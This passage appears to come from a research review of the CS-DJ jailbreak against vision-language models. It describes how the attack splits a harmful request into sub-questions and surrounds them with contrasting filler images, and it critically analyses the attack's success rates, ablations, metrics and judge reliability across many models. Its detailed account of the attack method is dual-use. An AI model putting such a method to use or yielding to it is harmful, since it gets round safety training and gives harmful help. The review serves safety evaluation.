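The researchers used these ideas to design their own attack, which repeatedly splits a request and uses similarity scores to control how far the pieces drift from the original aim. It also adds pictures illustrating the pieces and unrelated pictures like those in CS-DJ. They compared it with CS-DJ on eight commercial and five open models, using the same 750 requests as Yang and colleagues. The new attack succeeded more often on every model. Its success rate was 74% on GPT-4o, compared with 30% for CS-DJ, and 83% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 17%. The smallest difference was on InternVL3-8B, where the new attack reached 83% and CS-DJ 72%.

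Averaged over the 13 models, the success rate rose from 45.8% to 76.7%. Li and colleagues summarise this as a 67% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute increase is about 31 percentage points. The average harmfulness score rose from 0.56 to 0.68.

The attack also changes the pictures and the accompanying text, so these gains do not come from better splitting alone. In an ablation on GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 76.7% to 51.9% when a language model split the requests without the scoring procedure. Removing a part of the accompanying text that asks for fuller answers lowered it only to 71.2%. The content and arrangement of the pieces therefore had a large effect, which the amount of visual clutter alone would not explain.

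The direct evidence for the trade-off is weaker. Among the CS-DJ inputs, the correlation between on-topicness and out-of-distribution intensity was −0.232, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some negative correlation is expected anyway, because one score rises with similarity to the request and the other falls. On-topicness had a correlation of only 0.114 with harmfulness, and the doubtful formula makes even that hard to interpret. The success of an attack designed around the trade-off is better evidence, although it does not show that the attack succeeded because of the trade-off.

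The trade-off is still plausible, because the details that reveal a forbidden aim are often the ones a model needs in order to help with it. A helper that splits the tiramisu request too finely might ask where coffee grows, how hens lay eggs and why food keeps longer in a refrigerator. The chatbot would have no reason to refuse these questions, but its answers wouldn't help someone who wanted a recipe. Li and colleagues give a real example from CS-DJ. When GPT-4o received a split-up request for ways to spy on someone's private messages, it replied with the legal and ethical concerns about doing so, and the judge counted this as a successful jailbreak.

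Li and colleagues argue that excessive splitting loses the original intent, which could also explain the drop in success rate at nine sub-questions. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that too many pieces may reveal the intent. Either could happen, depending on what the helper writes. Nine questions about mascarpone, coffee and sponge biscuits would make the dessert obvious, but it would stay hidden if the questions were only about food in general. The model's answers could show which happened, because it should refuse more often if it recognises the intent and give more harmless generalities if the intent is lost. Yang and colleagues report only success rates for this ablation, and an accurate judge would count both kinds of answer as failures.

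## Surrounding the questions with unrelated images

The second component of CS-DJ surrounds the three question tiles with nine filler tiles, each showing a picture unrelated to the request. Yang and colleagues also want these pictures to differ from one another, because they suspect that a model detects harm more easily when the parts of an image are similar.

### Choosing the pictures one at a time

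The pictures come from a random sample of 10,000 images in a public collection. Checking every possible set of nine would mean comparing more than $10^{30}$ combinations, so a program picks the pictures one by one. It starts with the picture least similar to the request:

$$I_c^{1} = \arg\min_{I \in \mathcal{D}} \cos\big(v(Q), v(I)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the request, $\mathcal{D}$ is the sample and $I$ is any picture in it. CLIP turns the request and the picture into the vectors $v(Q)$ and $v(I)$, and $\arg\min$ stands for the picture that makes the expression smallest. The subscript $c$ stands for "contrasting". Once $j-1$ pictures are in place, the program picks the next one by

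$$I_c^{j} = \arg\min_{I \in \mathcal{D}} \left( \cos\big(v(Q), v(I)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} \cos\big(v(I_c^{i}), v(I)\big) \right)$$

The sum adds up the candidate's similarity to every picture already chosen. Suppose the request is for a tiramisu recipe, and the sample holds two photographs of motorways, with similarities to the request of 0.05 and 0.06, and one of a coral reef, with a similarity of 0.08. The program takes the first motorway because it has the lowest similarity. If the second motorway has a similarity of 0.90 to the first, it now scores 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96. If the reef has a similarity of 0.40 to the first motorway, it scores 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48, so the program takes it next, although it is slightly closer to the request than the second motorway is.

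By the ninth choice, only one of the nine terms comes from the request, so the later choices depend mainly on how much the pictures differ from one another. Because the program never revises an earlier choice, it may miss the best set. It also ignores the sub-questions, the only part of the image that the target model has to read.

### How much the filler adds

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the filler by sending 750 harmful requests to GPT-4o once for each kind of filler, always with three sub-questions. Without filler, the success rate was 18.80%, and three contrasting pictures raised it by 12.8 percentage points. The rate then rose more slowly, reaching 43.73% with nine pictures, and three more added little. The researchers then kept the number of filler tiles at nine and varied their content.

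| Filler | Attack success rate | Successes out of 750 | Distraction Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.80% | 141 | 0 |
| Nine tiles of random noise | 20.00% | 150 | – |
| One picture repeated nine times | 24.66% | 185 | 399.08 |
| Nine similar pictures | 32.53% | 244 | 1,378.77 |
| Nine contrasting pictures | 43.73% | 328 | 1,878.83 |

The gaps between the last three rows are very unlikely to be due to chance. But noise produced only nine more successes than no filler, which could easily be luck.

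The contrasting pictures also helped where splitting the query further had not. For self-harm and harm to animals, attacks with nine sub-questions succeeded only 7% and 5% of the time, while those with three sub-questions and nine contrasting pictures succeeded 18% and 19% of the time. For financial requests, the pictures raised the success rate from 29% to 73%. But in smaller composites, it made little difference whether the extra tiles held pictures or questions. Three sub-questions with three pictures succeeded 31.6% of the time, and six sub-questions with no pictures succeeded 29.86% of the time.

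The program picked the similar pictures for their closeness to the request, so they were both more like one another and closer to the forbidden subject than the contrasting pictures were. They may have given GPT-4o clues to what the sub-questions were about. In that case, the 11.2-point gap would reflect those clues rather than distraction by the contrasting pictures. The ablation did not include a set of pictures that were alike but unrelated to the request, such as nine pictures of motorways, which would help to separate the two explanations.

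Evidence from another attack suggests that unrelated pictures are not always the best filler. In *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that pictures related to the request gave higher success rates than unrelated ones in all 14 comparisons, by 1 to 19 points. Their attack disguises the request in a different way, so the related pictures may have helped the models understand it rather than distracting them.

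The effect of the number of pictures is also hard to isolate. Yang and colleagues added pictures in new rows, which made the composite taller. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, whose later tests vary one image property at a time, report that earlier comparisons of tile counts were confounded by how visible the harmful text was. Part of the accompanying text also refers to the filler pictures, and adding it raised the success rate with nine contrasting pictures by four percentage points.

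A repeat of the full attack gives another reason for caution. Li and colleagues ran the published code on the same version of GPT-4o, with the same requests and judge, and obtained a success rate of 30.27%. This is 13.5 points below the figure in the ablation, a larger difference than the one between similar and contrasting pictures. Something other than the choice of pictures evidently moved the rate by at least as much, perhaps the wording of the sub-questions, the random sample of images or a change in the provider's service. The ablation may still be sound, because it compares conditions within one team's set-up, and six runs of the full attack by Yang and colleagues averaged 42.24%.

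### What the noise result rules out

If filler worked purely by diluting attention, noise and the repeated picture should both have matched the contrasting pictures, at about 44%. Noise added only 1.2 points, about 5% of the 24.9 points that contrasting pictures added, and the repeated picture added 5.9. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DMN*, reached a compatible result with an attack that uses several separate images, and attributed its success to the images' content rather than their number.

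The noise result is also evidence against the idea that unfamiliar input is enough to defeat refusal. A grid of static and written questions is surely at least as unlike ordinary safety training examples as one with photographs instead of static. If unfamiliarity alone were enough, the noise version should have worked too. Anyone who explains the attack by out-of-distribution input needs to specify before the experiment which kinds of unfamiliarity matter.

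Yang and colleagues explain the result by saying that GPT-4o easily recognises noise as having little information, and that only pictures with "higher information complexity" distract it. Technically, random noise contains more information than a photograph. It has no regular patterns to compress, so a noise image usually makes a larger file than a photograph of the same dimensions. "Complexity" here must therefore mean something like recognisable objects and scenes. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' broader claim that the pictures' complexity drives success and their content does not, because noise differs from photographs in having no recognisable content, and the contrasting pictures differ from the similar ones in what they show.

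### Distraction Distance, worked through

To calculate Distraction Distance, Yang and colleagues treat the request and each filler picture as a node and add up the distances between their CLIP vectors:

$$DL = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert_2$$

$DL$ is the Distraction Distance, $N$ is the number of nodes, $v_i$ is the CLIP vector of node $i$, and $\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert_2$ is the straight-line distance between two vectors. The formula counts every pair twice. With $k$ filler pictures there are $k+1$ nodes, so the formula has $k(k+1)$ terms.

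The published totals make it possible to estimate the typical distances. The request and nine pictures make ten nodes and 90 terms. Of these, 18 link the request to a picture and 72 link one picture to another. When all nine pictures are the same, the 72 terms between pictures are zero, so the distance between the request and the picture is

$$\frac{399.08}{18} \approx 22.2$$

If the similar pictures lie about equally far from the request, their average distance from one another is

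$$\frac{1378.77 - 399.08}{72} \approx 13.6$$

The same calculation for the contrasting pictures gives about 20.6. Averaged over all 90 terms, the distance in the contrasting set is 20.9.

These figures also show that the metric doesn't match the selection method. Two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart, which would limit the total for ten nodes to 180. The published totals are far higher, so the researchers must have used vectors of other lengths. The distances therefore depend on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, while the cosine similarity used to pick the pictures depends only on direction.

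A larger problem is that the total grows with the number of pairs. If the average distance stays at 20.9, the Distraction Distance for contrasting pictures rises roughly as follows:

| Contrasting pictures | Terms in the sum | Estimated Distraction Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 250 |
| 6 | 42 | 880 |
| 9 | 90 | 1,880 |
| 12 | 156 | 3,260 |

Going from nine pictures to twelve increases the metric by nearly three quarters, although the success rate barely moved.

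The metric also ranks some sets of filler in the wrong order. Three contrasting pictures score about 250 and one picture repeated nine times scores 399, yet attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time with the three pictures and only 24.66% with the repeated one. The 250 is an estimate, and it may be too low because the first three pictures may lie further apart than the later ones. But to match the repeated picture's score, their average distance would have to be about 33, some 60% greater than in the full set of nine. Nine similar pictures score more than five times as high as three contrasting ones, but attacks succeeded about equally often with either set.

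Dividing the total by the number of terms does not solve the problem. The averages still rank the three sets of nine pictures correctly, at 4.4, 15.3 and 20.9. But three contrasting pictures would score about as high as nine, although the attack's success rate was 12 percentage points lower with three.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric tracks the success rate only when one dimension changes at a time, such as the number of pictures or how they are selected. They suggest CLIP may represent meaning differently from the target model. That may be true, but a better encoder would not change the number of pairs.

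The evidence is thin even along one dimension. The number of images would predict the effect of adding more just as well. Only three sets test the effect of how the images are selected, and three sets would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

The metric also leaves out the question tiles. An image without filler has a single node and a Distraction Distance of zero, whether it shows the whole request or six sub-questions, even though the whole request succeeded 3.20% of the time and the six sub-questions 29.86%. Yang and colleagues offer the metric as an estimate of how far an input is out-of-distribution, but they attribute part of the distribution shift to splitting the request, which the metric cannot measure.

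### Whether the filler has to be pictures

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this with Text-DJ, the February 2026 attack whose filler is unrelated, harmless written questions about general knowledge, such as the capital of Canada. They compared Text-DJ with CS-DJ on six models, using the same 750 requests and judge as Yang and colleagues.

| Model | CS-DJ | Text-DJ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 34.40% | 48.13% |
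| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.53% | 52.67% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 56.27% | 57.60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.80% | 59.33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.00% | 64.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.53% | 44.00% |

Text-DJ had the higher rate on every model. It also led on every model with a second set of 300 requests, by 0.3 to 15 points. This kind of attack therefore does not need pictures, and the Distraction Hypothesis cannot depend on the visual richness of photographs. The researchers conclude that "semantic distraction", meaning unrelated subject matter, is more effective than visual distraction.

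The table somewhat exaggerates the advantage of written filler, because Text-DJ also positions the sub-questions differently from CS-DJ. When the researchers used CS-DJ's positions in an ablation on the three Qwen3-VL models, Text-DJ's lead fell from 13.7 to 5.5 points on the smallest model and from 14.1 to 12.3 on the middle one, and it disappeared on the largest. The lead also shrank when each attack had five attempts. CS-DJ then succeeded at least once for 70% to 82% of requests, and Text-DJ for 75% to 83%.

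The effect of adding more written filler depended on the model. On the two smaller models, the success rate rose up to nine filler questions, then fell with twelve, by 3 points on the smallest model and 8 on the middle one. On the largest model, it stayed between 54% and 58% with any number of filler questions, including none. This levelling off resembles the result for pictures on GPT-4o, but a simple version of the overload account does not predict a decline after nine. Beyond that point, more filler may prevent the model from giving useful answers, although the success rates alone cannot confirm this.

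Choosing the most unrelated questions, rather than random ones from the same pool, raised the success rate by 10.9 points on the smallest model and 4.5 on the middle one, but lowered it by 0.8 on the largest. Every question in the pool was harmless and off the subject, so this ablation avoids the confound in the comparison between similar and contrasting pictures. The result for the smallest model is therefore better evidence that the degree of contrast itself can matter, at least for that model.

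Rearranging the same twelve tiles into grids of other shapes or lowering the resolution changed the success rate by less than four points on each model. The changing shape of the composite is therefore less likely to explain the gains from extra pictures in the GPT-4o ablation, though GPT-4o may handle large images differently.

The results for the largest Qwen3-VL model are the hardest to explain as distraction. The three sub-questions without filler had a success rate of 56.5%, about the same as either attack. By a similar comparison, CS-DJ's pictures added about 4 percentage points on the smallest model and 11 on the middle one, compared with 25 on GPT-4o. These figures are rough because the two attacks' question tiles do not look exactly alike.

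The largest model complied with the bare sub-questions about twice as often as the smaller ones did. This makes it harder to argue, in defence of the overload account, that clutter does not affect the largest model because it has capacity to spare. If spare capacity helps a model detect harm, this model should have refused the bare sub-questions more often than the smaller ones.

Filler might instead work by making the input as a whole look harmless. General-knowledge questions and ordinary photographs suggest an innocent purpose, while noise does not. In *VERA-V*, Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026) tested a different attack with 50 requests on Qwen2.5-VL. A toxicity detector flagged 68% of the images without filler but only 27% of those with it. The attack's success rate was 65% without filler and 80% with it, a gap that could be due to chance in so small a sample. The drop in detection is too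 large to be due to chance, but the target model may not judge images as this separate detector does. The explanation also fits poorly with Reza and colleagues' finding that filler pictures worked better when they depicted the harmful subject itself.

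## Success rates against closed-source models

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the complete CS-DJ attack, with three question tiles, nine contrasting pictures and the full accompanying text, on four closed-source models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were 2024 versions, and GPT-4V was a preview from November 2023. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four, so the results reflect the safety training of that period.

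### The comparison with Hades

The 750 requests came from the test set of Hades, the earlier attack that uses generated harmful scenes, and were divided equally among violence, finance, privacy, self-harm and harm to animals. The researchers ran both attacks six times on every model and drew a new sample of pictures for each run of CS-DJ. The judge was Beaver-Dam-7b, a language model trained on human ratings of answers. The ensemble rates in the table cover all six attempts.

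| Model | Hades, single attempt | CS-DJ, single attempt | Hades, ensemble | CS-DJ, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.08% | 57.80% | 12.00% | 77.20% |
| GPT-4o | 5.51% | 42.24% | 10.13% | 65.86% |
| GPT-4V | 20.33% | 45.44% | 45.06% | 71.86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.20% | 64.11% | 14.79% | 81.46% |
| Average | 10.28% | 52.40% | 20.50% | 74.10% |

CS-DJ had a higher success rate than Hades in every category on every model. CS-DJ as a whole was therefore the more effective attack on these models. The comparison does not establish Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion that distracting a model's attention is the more effective strategy, because CS-DJ splits the request and Hades does not. Splitting alone, without filler pictures, succeeded 18.80% of the time on GPT-4o, more than three times the rate for Hades.

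The two attacks also ranked the models differently. GPT-4V was by far the most vulnerable to Hades but the second most resistant to CS-DJ, after GPT-4o. A model's resistance to a harmful picture is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to a split request in a collage.

Success rates varied widely by category. On GPT-4o, CS-DJ succeeded with 71% of financial requests, 59% of those about privacy and 51% of those about violence, but only 16% for self-harm and 15% for harm to animals. On the other three models, it succeeded with 76% to 89% of financial requests and 12% to 27% of those about harm to animals. As with splitting alone, every category had the same amount of clutter, so uneven safety training is a likelier reason for the differences than the clutter. The judge may also have been more likely to count general remarks about money as harmful than general remarks about animals.

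### What six attempts add

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For GPT-4o, with $p = 0.4224$ and $k = 6$, this gives $1 - 0.5776^6$, or about 96%. The observed ensemble rate was 65.86%. If the attempts had been independent, about 28 of the 750 requests would have failed all six times, but 256 did. Successes therefore clustered on certain requests. Requests that succeeded at least once did so in nearly four of the six attempts on average.

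Some of this clustering comes from the differences between categories, which the same formula can take into account:

| Category (GPT-4o) | Single attempt | Expected from six independent attempts | Observed ensemble rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 70.77% | 99.9% | 92.66% |
| Privacy | 58.55% | 99.5% | 83.33% |
| Violence | 50.77% | 98.6% | 80.66% |
| Self-harm | 15.77% | 64.3% | 37.33% |
| Harm to animals | 15.33% | 63.2% | 35.33% |
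| Average | 42.24% | 85.1% | 65.86% |

Accounting for differences between categories lowers the expected rate from 96% to 85%, which explains about 11 of the 30 points between the expected and observed rates. The other 19 points must come from differences between requests in the same category. Some requests may be milder than others, or easier to split into innocent-looking pieces. If the six runs reused the same sub-questions, a badly split request would also have failed every time. The researchers set the models to generate text with little randomness, which makes answers more repeatable.

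The pictures, by contrast, came from a new sample each time, and this evidently did not turn many failures into successes. The selection method probably found similarly unrelated pictures in every sample, so the result does not show that filler is unimportant. Much the same clutter, however, got past the model's refusal for some requests and repeatedly failed to do so for others. The Distraction Hypothesis could still be right if clutter weakens refusal for every request, but only enough to let the milder ones through. That is plausible, although it makes the apparent harmfulness of the request at least as important as the load.

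Ensemble rates matter for security because an attacker can try again, but they are more sensitive to a judge's false alarms than single-attempt rates are. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers at random. With one attempt per request, 5% of the requests that never succeeded would count as successes. With six attempts, the figure would be $1 - 0.95^6$, or about 26%. The inflation would be smaller if the judge's errors tended to recur on the same requests.

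### How much ordinary framing remains

The text accompanying the composite image has three parts. One states the task, another gives the model a role in an imagined setting, and the last misleadingly suggests that the filler pictures might be useful. Yang and colleagues added these parts one at a time in a test on GPT-4o, running the 750 requests once for each version.

| Accompanying text | Attack success rate | Successes out of 750 |
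|---|---|---|
| Task only | 32.00% | 240 |
| Task and role | 39.73% | 298 |
| Task, role and misleading remark | 43.73% | 328 |

The role added 58 successes, about three standard errors for two independent samples of this size, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. The misleading remark added 30, or about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance. With the remark, the success rate rose from 50% to 57% for privacy but did not improve for violence.

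Yang and colleagues interpret the whole text as a way of dispersing the model's attention further. This fits the remark about the pictures, which directs the model to irrelevant material. It fits the role less well, because a role adds little to look at or work out. The role does supply an innocent reason for the questions, as role play does in text-only jailbreaks. Yet the gain from the role is better supported than the gain from the remark.

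Still, the role accounts for less than 8 of the 43.73 percentage points, and the attack worked on nearly a third of the requests without it, so role play is clearly not the main reason for the attack's success. It is harder to say how much framing contributes to the 32% success rate without the role, because the task wording itself assumes that the sub-questions deserve an answer. Asking the model first to consider whether it should answer would show how much depends on that assumption. Another test would be to add the role to three sub-questions without filler. If the role raised the success rate as much there as in a crowded image, its effect would not depend on clutter.

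Ordinary framing can be fairly effective without a collage. For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), 26 experienced testers wrote 726 adversarial prompts, half of them typed and half combining text with an image. Role play was the most common strategy, used in 254 prompts, while 66 relied mainly on noise or distraction. Human raters judged about 19% of GPT-4o's answers harmful and about 11% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Across the four models tested, the typed prompts worked slightly better than their counterparts with images. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for CS-DJ because the requests and judges were different.

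### Later tests on GPT-4o and newer models

In *OmniSafeBench-MM* (December 2025), Jia, Liao and colleagues compared CS-DJ with other attacks using a new set of requests covering 50 kinds of harm. They scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, from 1 to 5 for how well it met the request, and from 1 to 5 for how detailed it was. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if it scored at least 3 on all three scales.

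This rule excludes many answers that a simpler judge might accept. Suppose helping with desserts counted as harmful, and the cooking chatbot answered the split-up tiramisu request by saying that the dish combines coffee, cheese and biscuits. That answer might be judged harmful and responsive to the request, but it would fail for lack of detail.

Together with the repeat of the attack by Li and colleagues and the October 2026 tests by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, this makes four measurements of CS-DJ on GPT-4o:

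| Researchers | Requests | Judge | Success rate on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 750 from Hades | Beaver-Dam-7b | 42.24% |
| Li and colleagues | The same 750 | Beaver-Dam-7b | 30.27% |
| Chen, Dawoud and colleagues | 313 from StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini with a scoring guide | 28% |
| Jia and colleagues | New set, 50 kinds of harm | Three scores | 23.00% |

The original figure is the highest of the four. The three later figures are all well above the rates for plain requests, so the attack worked on GPT-4o, but a single attempt probably succeeded closer to a quarter or a third of the time than half.

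Jia and colleagues also tested several newer closed-source models. Their average scores help to show what kind of answers the attack produced.

| Model | Success rate | Harmfulness (1–10) | Meets the request (1–5) | Detail (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.73% | 2.04 | 2.44 | 3.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.27% | 2.87 | 2.50 | 2.44 |
| GPT-4o | 23.00% | 3.12 | 2.75 | 2.79 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 23.40% | 2.96 | 2.77 | 3.06 |
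| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.00% | 3.58 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash | 47.53% | 4.21 | 3.46 | 3.58 |

GPT-5 had the lowest success rate and the most detailed answers. Its low scores on the other two scales suggest that it often gave a full answer to a harmless version of the question. A judge that counted length and detail as compliance could easily have ranked it among the most vulnerable models.

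CS-DJ's lead over Hades was also much smaller here. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, CS-DJ succeeded 32.00% of the time and Hades 24.53%. Yang and colleagues had found a gap of 55 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model, requests and judge all differed between the two studies, so any of them could explain the change.

In tests by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, CS-DJ succeeded 32% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 37%. The interval for GPT-4o was 24% to 34%, and the two overlap too much to show which model is more vulnerable to CS-DJ. The tests also show that an attack can have a high success rate without visual clutter. An attack that disguises the text of the request in a single uncluttered image succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o but at most 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the two models evidently have different weaknesses.

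### Why the figures differ

The choice of requests can change the result severalfold. The success rate Yang and colleagues measured on GPT-4o would have been 60% if they had used only their financial, privacy and violence requests, and 16% if they had used only those about self-harm and harm to animals. Their average weights the five categories equally, which is a reasonable convention but does not reflect how often attackers make such requests or how much damage the answers could do. In the tests by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, the rate on GPT-4o ranged from 20% for illegal goods and services to 42% for disinformation.

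The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. The 42.24% and 65.86% figures for GPT-4o describe the same six runs, and quoting only the second makes the attack look about 50% stronger.

A judge's mistakes can push the rate up or down. Suppose 25% of a model's answers are truly harmful, and a judge recognises 90% of those but also flags 20% of the others. The reported rate would be

$$0.90 \times 25\% + 0.20 \times 75\% = 37.5\%$$

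Yang and colleagues do not report checking Beaver-Dam-7b's judgments against human raters. In Li and colleagues' example, a legal and ethical warning counted as a jailbreak, which shows that such false alarms occur. Even the answer that Yang and colleagues print as a success against GPT-4o is largely a textbook-style overview of its subject.

The judge used by Chen, Dawoud and colleagues gives each answer a refusal mark $r$, which is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the answer is from 1 to 5. The score is

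$$J = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

and an answer counts as a success if $J$ is at least 0.5. An answer that does not refuse and gets 3 on both scales just qualifies, since $(3+3-2)/8 = 0.5$.

To check this judge, a person labelled 250 answers to a different image attack and agreed with it on 80% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

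Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.594 means that the judge achieved roughly three fifths of the possible improvement over chance agreement, which works out to about 51%. This kappa is only moderate, but the sample deliberately included many borderline answers, and agreement on ordinary ones is probably better. Using the person's labels would have changed the estimated success rates by about 7 percentage points at most. In one condition, however, the rates from two automated judges differed by 18 points, more than the gap between the second and fourth measurements on GPT-4o.

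Van Doren and Ford's 17 human raters agreed well with one another, reaching about 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. They agreed less on Claude's answers, which included many outright refusals.

The provider's filters also affect success rates against closed-source models. The share of requests that got no usable answer from the Claude service ranged from 1% to 100%, depending on which filler pictures Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used. They counted these cases as failed attacks, which is fair as a measure of what an attacker can get from the service, but the model may never have been exposed to the distraction in those cases.

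### Models released in 2026

In *PHANTOM* (June 2026), Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues tested CS-DJ on six closed-source models released that year. They selected 1,100 ready-made attacks, 20 for each of 55 kinds of harm, and sent them to every model.

| Model | Success rate | Lowest and highest category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.82% | 61% and 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.16% | 69% and 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.82% | 49% and 94% |
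| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.82% | 50% and 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.45% | 50% and 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.18% | 39% and 86% |

Gallivanone and colleagues report far higher success rates than the 9.73% that Jia and colleagues measured on GPT-5 half a year earlier, but both the models and the measurement had changed. Gallivanone and colleagues relied on one automated judge, did not check the answers by hand, and used a different helper model to write the sub-questions. They do not make clear whether they first selected attacks that had worked on open models, which would raise the rates. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are identical in four of the ten categories, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

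The researchers advise treating the success rates as relative to their judge. They note that recent models seldom comply fully with a harmful request and more often include harmful content in a longer answer that also contains harmless material. A model that tries to answer while leaving out the harmful part can therefore score worse than one that refuses. Two judges could disagree about answers like GPT-5's in the earlier test, which were detailed but mostly harmless.

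The results are still informative, because the judge does not flag everything. It gave Claude Opus 4.7 a success rate of only 3% under another attack that hides text in an image. CS-DJ evidently got these models to answer many requests that they would refuse in another form. It is uncertain how much real help the answers contained, and a check by human raters or a second scoring under the stricter rule of Jia and colleagues would do much to settle this.

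The results for weaker models are hard to explain if crowded images defeat refusal simply by overloading a model, because these models should then have been among the easiest to jailbreak. Gallivanone and colleagues measured a success rate of only 6% on LLaVA-1.6, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues measured 0% on its predecessor, LLaVA-1.5. Most likely, these models could not read the sub-questions or combine the answers well enough to give harmful help.

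## Controlled tests of whether clutter matters

Yang and colleagues' filler ablations changed the shape of the composite and the subject of the pictures as well as the amount of clutter. Testing whether clutter itself weakens refusal requires varying only the clutter. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues tried to do this in October 2026, but their first two attempts went wrong.

### Changing one property at a time

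The researchers used 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three open models: Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. They tested a fourth open model, InternVL3.5-8B, separately. In each comparison, the harmful instruction stayed the same, character for character, and only the image around it changed.

Besides pixel variety, file size and CLIP similarity, they recorded the number of tiles and whether the filler was noise, photographs or computer-generated scenes. They credited an effect to a property only when no other property had changed, which excludes many comparisons. For example, replacing noise with photographs changes the pixel values, the file size and the kind of filler at once.

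The rule does not protect against properties that nobody measured. The researchers acknowledge that they adopted it after collecting the data, which makes it weaker than a plan fixed in advance. Five of their 13 main tests remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and only one of those five met the rule for crediting a single property.

They also tested whether any picture would work. When an ordinary, unrelated photograph was attached to the typed request, the success rate was 0% on GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen, 5% on Gemma and 11% on GLM. Each rate was within about two percentage points of the rate without a picture.

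### The missing questions

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the number of tiles by building versions of the CS-DJ composite with one, four and twelve tiles. In the first series the image grew as tiles were added, and in the second its overall size stayed the same. The attack's success rose steeply with the number of tiles in both series.

| Tiles | GPT-4o, growing image | Gemma, growing image | GLM, growing image | Gemma, fixed size | Qwen, fixed size |
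|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 16.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 19.5% | 21.1% | 6.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 30.7% | 61.7% | 82.1% | 45.7% | 20.9% |

The researchers withdrew both series as evidence about clutter, although these figures look like strong support for the Distraction Hypothesis. When they audited their images, they found that the program had filled them from an ordered list of twelve tiles with the three question tiles at the end, so the versions with one and four tiles contained no questions. Most of the rise came between four tiles and twelve, when the questions appeared, and would be expected even if clutter had no effect.

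The rates for the smaller versions are odd. GLM supposedly complied with 21% of the requests when it could not read any of the questions. The filler images in that series were scenes generated to match each request, so they may have conveyed its subject. The judge may also have misjudged some answers.

Yang and colleagues did not make this mistake, because every version of their filler ablation included all three question tiles. Their result for the number of pictures still has the problem of the changing image size.

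### One picture or nine

In the corrected test, every image had twelve tiles of equal size, with the three questions in the bottom row. The nine filler tiles showed nine crops of one picture, three pictures spread over three tiles each, or nine different pictures.

| Distinct filler pictures | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 46.0% | 20.8% |
| 9 | 45.4% | 22.0% |

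The attack success rate on Gemma hardly changed. On Qwen it rose by 3.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). With 120 requests from another set, the rate fell by 7.5 points on Gemma and rose by 4.2 points on Qwen when the number of pictures increased from one to nine, but neither change was statistically significant.

In other comparisons with 313 requests on these two models, the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect was roughly 8 to 10 points. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one Yang and colleagues found on GPT-4o, where nine contrasting pictures beat one repeated picture by 19 points. A small effect on Qwen remains possible. In Text-DJ, choosing the most unrelated written filler raised success on the same model by 4.5 points, close to the 3.5 found here.

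The conflict with the GPT-4o result may not be real. Yang and colleagues repeated the picture most similar to the request, so their two conditions differed in what the pictures showed as well as in how varied they were. Nine crops of one picture also vary more than nine copies of it. Nobody has run the corrected test on GPT-4o, which may respond differently from the two much smaller open models.

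The corrected test concerns the variety of the pictures, which CS-DJ's selection method tries to maximise. It does not show whether the number of tiles matters. Testing that would require keeping the questions visible at the same size in images with different numbers of tiles, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

### Clutter around an undisguised request

Another series of tests used the format of FigStep, an earlier attack that shows the whole request as text in an image. The researchers shrank this text to a quarter of the image and filled the rest with blank tiles, unrelated photographs or scenes matching the request. Because they did not split or disguise the request, any gain had to come from the surroundings or the smaller text.

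| Surroundings | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-9B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
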